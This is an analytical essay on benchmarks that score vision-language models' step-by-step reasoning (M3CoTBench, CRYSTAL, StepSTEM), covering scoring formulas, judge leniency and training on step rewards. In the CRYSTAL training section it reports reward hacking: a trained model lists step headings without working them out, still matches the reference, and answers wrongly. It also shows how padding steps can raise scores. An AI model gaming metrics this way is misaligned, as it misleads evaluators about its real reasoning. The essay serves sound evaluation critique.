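The prompt doesn't mention this pattern. It asks for "a step-by-step answer, including all intermediate reasoning steps", in wording close to MME-CoT's, and prescribes only that the final answer come at the end.

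M3CoTBench reports four kinds of score:

- **Correctness** is step precision, recall and F1 against the best-fitting reference solution.
- **Efficiency** is the number of correct steps per second. A separate latency score divides the time taken with the step-by-step prompt by the time taken with the direct prompt.
- **Impact** is the same difference in accuracy as MME-CoT's stability and efficacy, but over all the questions together.
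- **Consistency** measures whether a model's traces for the same task put the parts in the same order.

To score consistency, the program finds the longest sequence of parts that two traces share in the same order, then divides its length by the length of the longer trace. If one trace goes "examination, features, diagnosis" and another goes "features, examination, diagnosis", the shared sequence has two parts and the score is 2/3. The program compares each trace with the order that best fits the model's own traces, so a model can score well even if doctors would not use that order.

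Efficiency can also be misleading. LLaVA-Med, a small medical model, has the highest efficiency, at 0.35 correct steps per second, because it is fast, but it has the lowest F1 of all 18 models. Efficiency also depends on the hardware, and the closed models ran on different machines from the open ones.

The table compares the two newer benchmarks with the method of Jiang and colleagues.

| | MME-CoT | VCR-Bench | M3CoTBench |
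|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of the steps | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Reference solutions per question | One or more | One | One or more |
| Matching for recall | Every detail | Every detail, including times | Strict on examination type and conclusion, looser on the rest |
| Separate perception and reasoning F1 | No | Yes | No |
| Effect of the prompt on answers | Stability and efficacy | Accuracy of five models under both prompts | Impact |
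| Efficiency | Relevance and reflection | Not scored | Time |
| Order of steps | Not scored | Not scored | Consistency |

### General and medical models

Models built for medicine do not come out ahead. These are the main results, with the medical models in the last five rows:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct, direct | Correct, step by step | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5 | 70.1 | 66.1 | 60.2 | 60.1 | −0.1 |
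| Qwen3-VL-Thinking-30B | 63.3 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 52.0 | 55.5 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.3 | 63.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 | 58.1 | +1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 62.2 | 56.9 | 59.4 | 63.8 | 57.7 | −6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.6 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 51.3 | 51.1 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 64.2 | 48.3 | 55.1 | 58.8 | 58.3 | −0.5 |
| Lingshu-32B | 65.7 | 53.8 | 59.2 | 51.8 | 45.0 | −6.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 64.0 | 52.3 | 57.6 | 50.0 | 42.1 | −7.9 |
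| MedGemma-27B | 48.3 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 45.5 | −0.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 51.2 | 47.9 | 49.5 | 41.9 | 34.9 | −7.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 36.3 | 26.3 | 30.5 | 29.4 | 29.3 | −0.1 |

With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 ranks second of the 18 models on accuracy but twelfth on F1. *M3CoTBench* reports that GPT-5 often skipped the steps and gave only the answer. Lingshu-32B has a higher F1 than GPT-5, although its accuracy is 13 points lower. Its higher F1 is therefore weak evidence that it reasons better about medical images than GPT-5.

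Which model is most accurate also depends on the prompt. InternVL3.5-30B leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.6 points when both answer directly and trails it by 2.4 when both write out their steps.

### A blood cell that changes type

One of the paper's examples is a true-or-false question about whether a pictured blood cell is a lymphocyte. The answer is "false" because the cell is an eosinophil, another kind of white blood cell. Qwen3-VL-Instruct-30B gets this right when it answers directly and wrong when it answers step by step.

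The reference steps are the type of examination, the cell's features (a two-lobed nucleus and many pinkish-orange granules), and the conclusion that the cell is an eosinophil. The model instead reports a large round nucleus and no visible granules. It then lists the features of lymphocytes, finds that they fit its description, and answers "true".

The paper gives no step scores for this trace, but recall should be 0/3 because the model gets the features and the cell type wrong and never names the type of examination. Precision is harder to predict because about half of the trace is general knowledge about white blood cells. If the judge drops those statements as background, precision will be close to zero. If it accepts them as sound medical analysis, precision could be around 0.5, even though the model has misread the cell.

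The developers argue that writing out the steps drew the model's attention away from the decisive features. They may be right, but a direct answer to a true-or-false question has an even chance of being correct by luck, so the example doesn't show that the model ever recognized the cell.

### Prompts that mirror the annotation

M3CoTBench's reference steps follow a pattern, which its developers could have put in the prompt. Doing so would probably raise recall most for models that follow instructions well.

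Another question in the benchmark shows a CT scan of a liver and asks for the most likely disease. The reference steps are that the image is a CT scan, that the liver contains an irregular dark mass, and that the likely diagnosis is liver cancer. A model might write, "The liver contains an irregular dark mass, so this is probably cancer." This answer has a recall of 2/3, and adding "This is a CT scan" would raise it to 3/3.

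Suppose two models read the scan equally well, and both score 0.67 under the existing prompt because they leave out the type of examination. If a new prompt asks for all four parts and only one model follows it, that model's score rises to 1.00 while the other's stays at 0.67, a gap due entirely to instruction following.

The existing prompt has a similar but less obvious problem. A model that happens to name the scan gains a third of the recall score for following a convention that isn't in the prompt. Stating the convention there would be fairer to models that could have followed it.

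A structured prompt can be even closer to the reference steps in video. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), a study of how models keep track of events, used a prompt that calls for a "Step-by-Step Event Ledger (timestamp, event type, running count)". VCR-Bench annotates a question about explosions in almost the same way, with one step for the explosion at 1:17, one for the explosion at 7:29, and one for the total of two. A model that filled in the ledger correctly would match all three reference steps.

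But listing times also gives a model more chances to be wrong. On the explosion question, o1 gave times under the open prompt without being asked, reporting three explosions at 66, 75 and 452 seconds. The judge rejected the first because it was more than three seconds from the annotated time, and accepted the other two. The wrong total counted as a fourth step, so precision was 2/4, while recall was 2/3. If a prompt made every model give times, recall might rise while precision fell.

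Strict output formats can also hide a model's ability. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Open-Source Vision-Language Models on Diverse Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025), the small model Phi-4 scored at or near zero on every dataset when it had to reason first. These scores mostly measure formatting, because the model failed to both reason and return its answer in valid JSON.

M3CoTBench acknowledges that it didn't test prompts that explicitly guide the steps. A useful test would run each model with both the open prompt and a four-part prompt. If F1 rose and accuracy didn't, the gain would probably come from the template. The judge already labels each step by type, so the benchmark could also report recall for each of the four parts. Readers could then see whether a model lost points for missing a tumour or for not saying "CT scan".

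### Whether steps help with medical images

Step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy for 15 of the 18 models in M3CoTBench, and the average change was −2.2 points. If a model's runs with and without step-by-step prompting differ on a fifth of the questions, as assumed for MME-CoT, the margin of error for one model is about 2.7 points. Eight losses and two gains exceed that margin.

Both of those gains came from Qwen3-VL-Thinking models, which reason under either prompt. The 30B version took 104 seconds per question with the direct prompt and 120 with the step-by-step prompt, so its gain doesn't show that reasoning beats answering directly. GPT-5 took 24 and 27 seconds, which suggests it also did similar work both times. This may be why its accuracy barely changed. Among the models that clearly switched from short answers to long ones, only GPT-4.1 gained, and its 1.3 points are within the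 margin.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, also found that step-by-step answers were often worse than direct ones, for both general and medical models. They think the signs of disease in an image are often too subtle for the models to detect reliably, and that further reasoning builds on the first misreading. In the study that included Phi-4, most models also lost accuracy when they had to reason first, but Llama 3.2 improved on colon pathology and Gemma 3 improved on endoscopy.

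A different prompt may not help if the model can't read the image properly. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on typical and atypical medical images with nine additional prompts, including a step-by-step one. None of the prompts closed the accuracy gap between the two kinds of image.

The effect in medicine is therefore in the same direction as on MME-CoT's perception questions, whereas the average effect on that benchmark's reasoning questions was close to zero. On VCR-Bench, writing out the steps raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 6.9 points, hardly changed the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and lowered the scores of the two open models in the comparison by between 4 and 5 points.

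Medical questions may behave like perception questions because many of them depend on reading the image correctly. M3CoTBench includes both visual tasks and tasks that need medical knowledge, so it could be used to test this. But its impact score combines all 13 tasks, so it would not show whether writing out the steps helps a model choose a treatment but makes it worse at reading the scan.

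## CRYSTAL and the effect of how many steps a model writes

MME-CoT can match one sentence in a trace to several reference steps, but CRYSTAL, the benchmark Barrios and Jin built for *Beyond Final Answers*, matches each written step to at most one. A model that writes five steps can therefore match at most five reference steps, and CRYSTAL's references average 11.6 steps. This limit explains most of the differences between models' step scores.

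CRYSTAL has 6,372 questions about images, taken from five existing sets. Nearly half are competition mathematics problems, and another 32% are school science questions. The rest ask about everyday photographs, fine visual details and charts.

### A reference merged from four models

Four open models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL3-76B, Gemma3-27B and Llama 4 Maverick) drafted the reference steps. Each received the image, the question and the correct answer. Together they usually produced 20 to 60 candidate steps per question. A program grouped steps with similar meanings and kept one from each group.

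A fifth model, Molmo-72B, then checked the merged steps for logic, order and agreement with the image, and a trained annotator checked them again. References failed for fewer than 5% of the questions, and the process started over for those.

Merging tends to make the references long. If one draft mentions the shadow under a knife and another mentions the vegetables beside it, the reference can include both. Barrios and Jin describe no rule for dropping a step that only one model wrote. For a question about whether a knife is lying flat or standing up, the reference has ten steps. They cover the blade, the handle, the tip, the shadow and the vegetables, and the last is "Select option A".

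The length of the reference also depends on how similar two steps must be before the program merges them. The paper's supplement gives this cut-off as 0.45 in the text but 0.70 in an illustration. With a higher cut-off, the program merges fewer steps, so the reference is longer.

### One match per step

CRYSTAL compares steps with a sentence encoder, whereas MME-CoT uses a judge. The encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists. CRYSTAL compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated sentences. A step written by the model can match a reference step if their similarity is at least 0.35. CRYSTAL then pairs the steps, using each one at most once.

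Match F1 is the step F1 for each question, averaged over all the questions.

A second score, Ordered Match F1, lowers the result if the matched steps are out of order:

Ordered Match F1 = Match F1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of matched steps in order)

To find that share, the program looks for the longest sequence of matched steps that follows the reference order, skipping other steps if necessary. If a trace gives the five steps of a reference in the order 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, the longest such sequence has four steps, so the share is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.94.

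Barrios and Jin report that none of the models with the best step scores keeps more than 60% of its matched steps in order. GPT-5-mini, which has the highest Match F1, keeps 56%. It matches about seven steps per question, and a random shuffle of seven steps would average about 50%. The model is unlikely to write its steps in almost random order. More likely, many observations have no natural order, and loose matching sometimes pairs a step with the wrong reference step on the same subject.

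### What the prompt asks for

The evaluation prompt instructs the model to analyse the image silently, without revealing its internal reasoning, and to reply with a JSON object containing a list of steps and an answer. Each step should be a single-clause sentence that adds a new, checkable fact. The only instruction about the number of steps is "Include enough steps to make the answer evident without filler."

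CRYSTAL therefore grades a short justification, which may differ from the reasoning that the model used to find the answer.

The models that drafted the references had different instructions. They had the answer, and the published prompt for everyday photographs stated that "15–20 items is typical". A model under test gets no indication that the reference will be so long, so it may reasonably give only three or four facts to show that a knife is lying flat.

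Models interpreted "enough" very differently. GPT-5.2 Instant wrote an average of 4.64 steps per question, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 17.10.

### Results for 20 models

The table shows 10 of the 20 models, ordered by accuracy. The last column is an estimate of the highest F1 a model could get with the number of steps it wrote.

| Model | Accuracy | Steps | Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated ceiling |
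|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.0 | 5.29 | 0.925 | 0.479 | 0.612 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7 | 7.37 | 0.827 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6 | 7.57 | 0.978 | 0.669 | 0.773 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0 | 17.10 | 0.701 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.81 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 51.2 | 5.76 | 0.892 | 0.498 | 0.612 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.2 | 10.56 | 0.819 | 0.704 | 0.718 | 0.95 |
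| GPT-5.2 Instant | 47.4 | 4.64 | 0.974 | 0.416 | 0.564 | 0.57 |
| Gemma3-4B | 28.7 | 5.72 | 0.878 | 0.506 | 0.618 | 0.66 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 25.5 | 1.31 | 0.709 | 0.134 | 0.215 | 0.20 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 24.7 | 3.94 | 0.961 | 0.370 | 0.512 | 0.51 |

GPT-5 has the highest accuracy of all 20 models but ties for seventh place on F1. Gemma3-4B has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5 but half its accuracy. Barrios and Jin conclude that getting the answer right and reasoning faithfully are separate abilities. They also find that 19 of the 20 models have higher precision than recall. They call this "cherry-picking", meaning that the models state a few safe steps and leave out the rest.

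Both findings look different once the number of steps is taken into account.

### The ceiling set by the number of steps

Suppose a model writes n steps, the reference has m, and k pairs match. Precision is k/n and recall is k/m, so F1 simplifies to

F1 = 2k / (n + m)

Because each step can match only once, k can't be larger than n or m. If the model writes fewer steps than the reference has, its best possible result is k = n, with perfect precision:

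highest F1 = 2n / (n + m)

With m at its average of 11.6, the maximum F1 for GPT-5's 5.29 steps is 0.63, and the model scores 0.612. For GPT-5-mini's 7.57 steps, the maximum is 0.79, and the model scores 0.773. Both models are within 0.02 of the maximum for the number of steps they wrote, so the gap between their scores comes almost entirely from the difference in step counts.

This estimate uses averages, so it isn't an exact limit. The true ceiling applies to each question separately, and references range from 3 to 42 steps. A model's average F1 can therefore slightly exceed the estimate, as MiniCPM-V-2.6's does. Gemini writes 17.1 steps on average, more than the reference average of 11.6, so the number of reference steps limits its matches instead. Its estimated ceiling is 2 × 11.6 / (17.1 + 11.6), or 0.81.

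The ceiling is a rough estimate, but it predicts F1 well. Across all 20 models, its correlation with F1 is 0.95, compared with 0.68 for accuracy.

The same formulas explain the finding about cherry-picking. On any question with at least one match, precision divided by recall equals m/n, so precision is higher than recall whenever the model writes fewer steps than the reference has, whatever those steps contain. The 19 models with higher precision all average fewer than 11.6 steps, and Gemini, the exception, averages more. The finding shows that most models write few steps, but not that they choose them selectively.

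### Twelve traces at the ceiling

The supplement includes 12 scored traces and gives the number of written and reference steps for each. In all 12, F1 is exactly the highest value that those two numbers allow, so a reader could calculate it without reading the trace.

Three of them show how little the content can matter:

| Question | Model's answer | Steps written | Reference steps | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
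| Comparing shaded areas in three squares | Right | 6 | 31 | 0.324 |
| Counting years above the average on a chart | Wrong | 8 | 6 | 0.857 |
| Finding an angle in a triangle | Wrong | 3 | 25 | 0.214 |

On the squares question, Qwen3-VL-32B works out that each shaded area is a quarter of its square and concludes that all three are equal. This is a reasonable short solution, although the model doesn't explain how it got the areas of the triangles. Barrios and Jin present it as an example of cherry-picking because it leaves out 25 reference steps, including proofs that triangles are congruent, but no six-step solution could have scored higher.

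The score would also change if the same text were divided differently. Several of the model's six steps contain two or three sentences, against the prompt's instructions. Splitting the text at every full stop would give 11 steps. If all of them matched, F1 would rise from 0.324 to 0.524.

On the chart question, Gemma3-12B puts the average at 9.5% when it is about 6.3%, and also misreads the value for 2007. The paper attributes the model's precision of 0.75 to these two errors. But the model wrote eight steps and the reference has six, so at least two steps had to go unmatched, and precision could not have exceeded 0.75 even if every number had been right.

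In the triangle problem, MiniCPM-V-2.6 identifies two equal sides and wrongly concludes that the triangle is equilateral. It then introduces an irrelevant regular hexagon. All three of its steps count as matches, so its precision is perfect. Its F1 is low only because its trace is short.

### Asking for eight steps instead of five

Prompting a model for eight steps could raise F1 considerably. The table assumes a reference of 11.6 steps and a model whose first five steps all match.

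| Steps written | Extra steps that match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 8 | All three | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 8 | Half | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 8 | None | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

If the three extra steps all match, F1 rises by 0.21, which is more than the 0.16 gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. An added step raises expected F1 if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1, so for a model at 0.60, the step needs only a more than 30% chance of matching.

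These figures show what could happen, but the actual effect might be smaller, because a model that had run out of useful observations might repeat itself or add steps that match nothing. Barrios and Jin didn't vary the number of steps they asked for, so their results don't show how large the effect is. Asking every model for about 4, 8 and 12 steps would show whether GPT-5-mini still leads GPT-5 when both write equally long lists.

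Specifying a number of steps would make the comparison fairer, but steps vary in how much reasoning they contain. In *s1* (2025), a study of text-only models, a model limited to 16 steps wrote an average of 96 tokens per step, compared with 56 when limited to 256 steps. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) similarly found that some reasoning models packed long stretches of reflection into a few steps. CRYSTAL's rule of one clause per step should reduce this problem, but the squares example shows that models don't always follow it.

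### Does low recall mean missing reasoning?

Barrios and Jin argue that recall is low because models omit reasoning steps, not because the references are too long. They cite Gemini's recall of 0.765 as evidence that a model can cover most of a reference.

Gemini's result shows that a model can match most of the reference steps if it writes enough, but Gemini wrote 17.1 steps per question, more than three times as many as GPT-5. By the same rough arithmetic, GPT-5 could get a recall of only about 0.46 with its 5.29 steps, and it got 0.479, so it couldn't have come near Gemini's score with a list that short. GPT-5 may have failed to work out the missing steps, or it may have left them out as not worth writing down. Recall doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

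A fairer test would ask GPT-5 for about 17 steps. If its recall stayed near 0.48, the case that it really misses steps would be much stronger. If its recall rose to Gemini's level, the original score would mostly have reflected how few steps it wrote.

GPT-5's accuracy is also 4 points higher than Gemini's. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the missing steps were unnecessary, but it gives no sign that leaving them out lowered GPT-5's accuracy.

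A good answer should leave out some of the reference steps. For a question about how many bars a chart has at the fourth tick from the left, the last two of the eight reference steps are to check that the count "matches the expected answer value" and to "Return the numeric value". The check makes sense only for a model that already has the answer, as the drafting models did, and returning the value isn't reasoning.

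### How reliable the matching is

A similarity of 0.35 is a low threshold, and sentence encoders can miss small differences that change the meaning. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about funding for grants had a similarity of 0.96 with a version that added the words "very well", but 0.98 with its negation.

Encoders have particular trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the encoders rated the correct answer as closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The older type of encoder, which is more similar to the one in CRYSTAL, scored 51%.

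Neither study tested CRYSTAL's own encoder, and comparing two statements is easier than checking whether 20% is "over 15%". But their results suggest that "the width is 10" could easily match "the width is 20", a problem for a benchmark that is mostly mathematics. In the café example, the trace that misread every count and price could get a high score because its steps are about the right things.

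Barrios and Jin checked the matching against human judgement. An annotator who couldn't see the similarity scores decided whether the two steps in each of 100 pairs meant the same thing. Barrios and Jin deliberately included many borderline cases in the sample.

| Similarity | Pairs | Program's decision | Annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 47 | No match | 47 |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 19 | Match | 13 |
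| 0.50 to 0.70 | 25 | Match | 16 |
| 0.70 and above | 9 | Match | 8 |

The overall agreement is 84%, but all 16 disagreements are among the 53 pairs that the program accepted, which means the annotator rejected 30% of those matches. This rejection rate matters more for F1 than the overall agreement, because only accepted matches add to the score. All 16 errors give models too much credit.

Barrios and Jin point out that ordinary traces should contain fewer hard cases, so the real error rate is probably lower. If it were as high as 30%, GPT-5-mini's F1 would fall from 0.77 to 0.54. A somewhat stricter threshold might not help much, since the annotator rejected about a third of the matches both below and above 0.50. All these rates are rough, though, because they come from one annotator and 53 accepted pairs.

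The paper's other check was to score five models with every combination of four encoders and five thresholds. The models ranked in the same order all 20 times. Barrios and Jin take this as indirect evidence that the matching agrees with human judgement, because unreliable encoders would produce conflicting rankings.

The stable rankings show that the choice of encoder doesn't determine which of these five models ranks first. But every combination used the same traces and references, so the step counts were also the same. If step counts largely determine F1, the rankings would be stable even with poor matching.

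The choice of encoder is questionable for a related reason. CRYSTAL uses the encoder that gave the highest average F1, 0.520 compared with 0.471 to 0.479 for the others. But a higher F1 doesn't mean the matching is more accurate, because accepting more false matches will also raise it.

### Training a model on its step score

Researchers can also use step scores as a reward in training. *R1-VL* (2025) had already rewarded vision-language models for including key steps. Barrios and Jin did this with two small models, using 30,312 questions and references from the same four drafting models. For each question, the model writes several replies, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The main part of the reward is

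- 0.65 + 0.35 × F1 if the answer is right
- 0.105 × F1 if the answer is wrong

A right answer without any matching steps therefore earns 0.65, and one whose steps match the whole reference earns 1.00. Even perfect steps earn only 0.105 if the answer is wrong. To save time, the training reward counts shared words instead of using the encoder. Training also penalized unusually long replies. Both models trained on answers and formatting alone before the step reward was added.

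| Model | Steps | Recall | F1 | Estimated ceiling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B, before | 3.75 | 0.325 | 0.432 | 0.49 | 37.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, after | 9.49 | 0.811 | 0.833 | 0.90 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before | 3.73 | 0.347 | 0.480 | 0.49 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after | 5.10 | 0.493 | 0.633 | 0.61 | 47.5 |

InternVL's F1 rose by 0.401, and its ceiling rose by 0.41 because it wrote more steps. After training, this small model had a higher F1 than any of the 20 models in the main comparison, although nine of them answered more questions correctly. Precision stayed at about 0.90, so the extra steps weren't random padding. But the same process produced the training and test references, so the model could also learn what kind of steps the references usually contain and how many.

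The accuracy gains of about 8 points are more impressive, because writing a longer list doesn't by itself make an answer correct. To find out where they come from, the researchers trained Qwen with other rewards:

| Reward | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.9 | 0.480 |
| Answer only | 44.3 | 0.429 |
| Answer and steps, added together | 44.9 | 0.426 |
| The reward above, from the start | 41.4 | 0.633 |
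| Answers first, then the reward above | 47.5 | 0.633 |

Rewarding only the answer produced 4.5 points of Qwen's 7.7-point gain, while its F1 fell. The last two rows have the same F1 but differ by 6 points in accuracy. Answers can therefore improve without a higher step score, and a higher step score is not a reliable sign of better answers.

The step reward may account for the remaining 3.2 points, but the comparison isn't equal because the answer-only training broke down after 1,500 rounds, while the two-stage version ran for 4,200. InternVL had no answer-only comparison, so its 8.15-point gain could come from the step reward, the practice on answers, or both. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, Qwen answers a true-or-false question with "A" before training and "true" afterward.

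The reward can also teach a model to list steps without working them out. In one example, a circle with a radius of 5 sits inside a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide, and the question asks for the rectangle's area. Before training, Qwen writes that the diameter is 10, the width is 10 and the length is 20, and correctly answers 200. After training, it writes six steps without numbers, such as "Identify the radius of the circle" and "Calculate the length of the rectangle", and answers 100. All six still match the reference. Barrios and Jin acknowledge that a reward based on shared words can't check the calculations.

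Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, address this by comparing each step's result, such as a number or an expression, instead of its wording. Their step reward is the share of written steps whose results match the reference in order, and it counts only if the final answer is right. Padding lowers this reward but leaving steps out doesn't, which is the opposite of recall's weakness. Li and colleagues say that the reward measures agreement with one reference solution, so a valid alternative may get only partial credit. The whole training procedure raised accuracy by 4.0 points on average across three sizes of Qwen3-VL, but they didn't test it without the step reward.

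Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *DRT* that step rewards can improve answers. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write compact traces with symbols in place of full sentences. A language model judge counted the reference steps that each trace reproduced. It separately counted useful steps, even if the trained model had divided the work differently from the reference.

Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 64.5% when the reward covered only the answer and format. It rose to 66.1% with credit for matching steps and to 67.2% with a bonus for useful and exploratory steps. All three versions started from the same model and used the same questions. When Xu and colleagues started from a model that wrote long, ordinary traces, the full step reward added only 0.6 points, so the benefit depends on the starting model.

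The best version was also 1.3 points more accurate than the original Qwen model, and its replies averaged 207 tokens instead of 1,140. They were shorter because of the earlier training on compact traces, which had already cut the average to 163 tokens. The step rewards made replies longer, from 160 tokens with the answer-and-format reward to 207 with the full reward. Some of the 2.7-point gain in accuracy between those two versions may therefore come from reasoning at greater length.

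## StepSTEM and the choice of reference solution and judge

The score of a reasoning trace can depend on which reference solution it is compared with and which judge grades it. StepSTEM, a benchmark of science and engineering problems, offers some evidence about the effect of the reference because some of its problems have two or three reference solutions.

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 283 problems from competitions, textbooks and other open sources. Of these, 205 are in engineering or physics. Eight experts kept a problem only if solving it required the image or if the image made the reasoning shorter. For 14 problems, the answer is a drawing.

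The reference solutions average 7.2 steps, of which about four are text and three are images, such as a geometric plot or a diagram of a system's states. Experts drew boxes around the important regions of each image.

The prompt asks for the same mixture of text and images. After each piece of written reasoning, the model must produce "an actual image output", and it must not substitute a table or a diagram made of text. The prompt also says, "Do not omit key reasoning or derivation steps." A second published prompt is for models that use an image generator as a tool. GPT-5.4 may have received that one, since it draws through a separate model called GPT-Image. If so, the models didn't all have the same instructions.

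### Two scores in one

StepSTEM combines a local score, which compares individual steps, with a global score, which covers the whole trace.

For the local score, a program uses the attention weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to estimate how closely each written step relates to each reference step. It then pairs the steps in order, though it can skip some. The text part of the local score is the average similarity of the pairs. For image steps, the program compares the boxed regions of the reference with patches of the images the model drew.

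For the global score, Qwen3.5-9B acts as a judge and decides whether the trace covers each important point in the reference. The two scores then combine as follows:

fused score = √((local² + global²) / 2)

This average is closer to the higher of its two inputs, unlike the harmonic mean used in F1. A local score of 0.2 and a global score of 1.0 give a fused score of 0.72, while their harmonic mean is 0.33.

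The fused score has no equivalent of precision for text, so extra sentences that match nothing don't lower it unless they contradict something the judge would otherwise have credited.

The judge is also much more lenient than MME-CoT's. Its instructions for text include "When uncertain between 0 and 1, prefer 1", and they let it credit a step that the model never wrote if a later equation implies it. A short solution to the triangle problem, such as "DE = 45 × 3/15 = 9", could therefore get credit for the similarity and the ratio as well as the answer.

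### A ranking that depends on drawing

Jin and colleagues tested 11 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, two leading models from early 2026. Neither can produce images, so both scored zero on every image step.

The table shows seven of the models. The fused scores are averages of the published subject scores, weighted by the number of problems. The last column gives a rough estimate from applying the same formula to the text scores alone.

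| Model | Draws images | Correct text answers (%) | Fused score | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 + GPT-Image | Yes | 33.2 | 71.5 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Yes | 15.6 | 67.1 | 62 |
| Bagel | Yes | 4.8 | 47.4 | 42 |
| Janus-Pro | Yes | 0.4 | 41.0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 38.3 | 38.1 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 38.3 | 37.9 | 69 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | No | 34.9 | 36.6 | 67 |

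Janus-Pro, a small open model, correctly answered one of the 269 problems that have text answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude each answered 103 correctly, but Janus-Pro has a higher fused score than either. A model that wrote perfect text but drew no images would score only about 55, because images make up about 45% of the reference steps.

GPT-5.4 leads Claude by 34 points on the fused score but trails it by about 2 points on text alone. Jin and colleagues interpret the zero scores as a fundamental limitation of models that can't draw. That interpretation is fair for the 14 drawing problems. For the other problems, the two models with the most correct answers drew nothing, so a lack of images is weak evidence that reasoning is missing.

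The fused score is more informative for comparing traces from the same model. GPT-5.4's traces average 78.4 when the answer is right and 68.8 when it is wrong, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces average 42.9 and 35.3, respectively. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the score measures the quality of reasoning. But the judge is instructed to treat a correct final derivation as "positive evidence for intermediate coverage", so a right answer can raise the score directly.

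### The same solution against two references

Of the 283 problems, 72 have a second reference solution, and 14 of those have a third. StepSTEM scores each trace against every available reference and keeps the highest score, as MME-CoT does for recall.

One problem is to find the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. The first reference solution calculates each mass's contribution from its position and velocity. The second uses an inertia tensor, a table of numbers describing how the mass is distributed, and multiplies it by the angular velocity. Both methods give the same answer.

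A simpler version with one mass shows what this does to a score. Suppose a 1 kg ball is 3 metres out along the i direction and 4 metres up along k, and it turns about the k axis at 2 radians per second. Two reference solutions might be:

| Step | Position and velocity | Inertia tensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The position is 3i + 4k | The position is 3i + 4k |
| 2 | The velocity is 6j | The moment of inertia about k is 9 |
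| 3 | The angular momentum is position × momentum | The product of inertia is −12 |
| 4 | The answer is −24i + 18k | The answer is −24i + 18k |

A model that writes out the first solution in full matches all four steps in the first reference, but only the position and the answer in the second. Its recall is 1.00 against the first reference and 0.50 against the second, even though it made no mistake.

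Jin and colleagues found that the same trace in StepSTEM could score very differently against different reference solutions. They plot the gap between each model's scores against the best- and worst-matching references but don't give its size in the text. For the two-mass problem, they report only each model's score against the better-matching reference. GPT-5.4 followed the first solution and scored 0.65, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the second and scored 0.70, and both got the right answer. Qwen3.5-122B partly followed the second solution, got one component of the answer wrong, and scored 0.36.

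The size of the gap also depends on the judge. In the one-mass example, a strict judge would reject the two inertia steps because the trace never mentions inertia. StepSTEM's judge might accept them, since the correct answer implies both numbers. A lenient judge therefore avoids penalizing models that use another method, but it also credits them with steps they may not have taken.

### Solutions that nobody annotated

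Keeping the best match prevents a model from losing points for using the second annotated method instead of the first, but it doesn't help a model that uses a valid method missing from the references.

In StepSTEM, 211 problems have only one reference solution. Some of these may have just one sensible solution, but only one of the 30 mathematics problems has a second reference, which seems low for a subject where several methods often work.

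Missing reference solutions matter most when two models have similar scores. If a model uses an unannotated method on 10% of the questions and loses half its recall on each, as in the one-mass example, its average recall falls by 5 points. On MME-CoT, GPT-4o's recall is 0.7 points above QVQ's, and about 12 such questions out of 837 could produce that gap.

How StepSTEM's team searched for alternative solutions could also favour some models. Experts looked for other methods themselves and also gave the problems to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, keeping any new solutions they had checked. This probably made the references more complete. But if a model under test supplied one of the references, its usual method is more likely to be included than another model's.

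Merging the solutions, as CRYSTAL does, has a different drawback: it lowers the recall of a correct solution that uses only one method. For the one-mass problem, the merged reference would have six steps: the two that both solutions share and two from each method. A model that solved the problem perfectly by either method would match only four of the six, for a recall of 0.67, and would have to use both methods to match them all.

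### What the experts checked

To test the automatic score, three experts graded the traces of four models on 20 problems. For each trace, they counted how many reference steps it covered in order before the first one it missed, then divided by the total number of steps.

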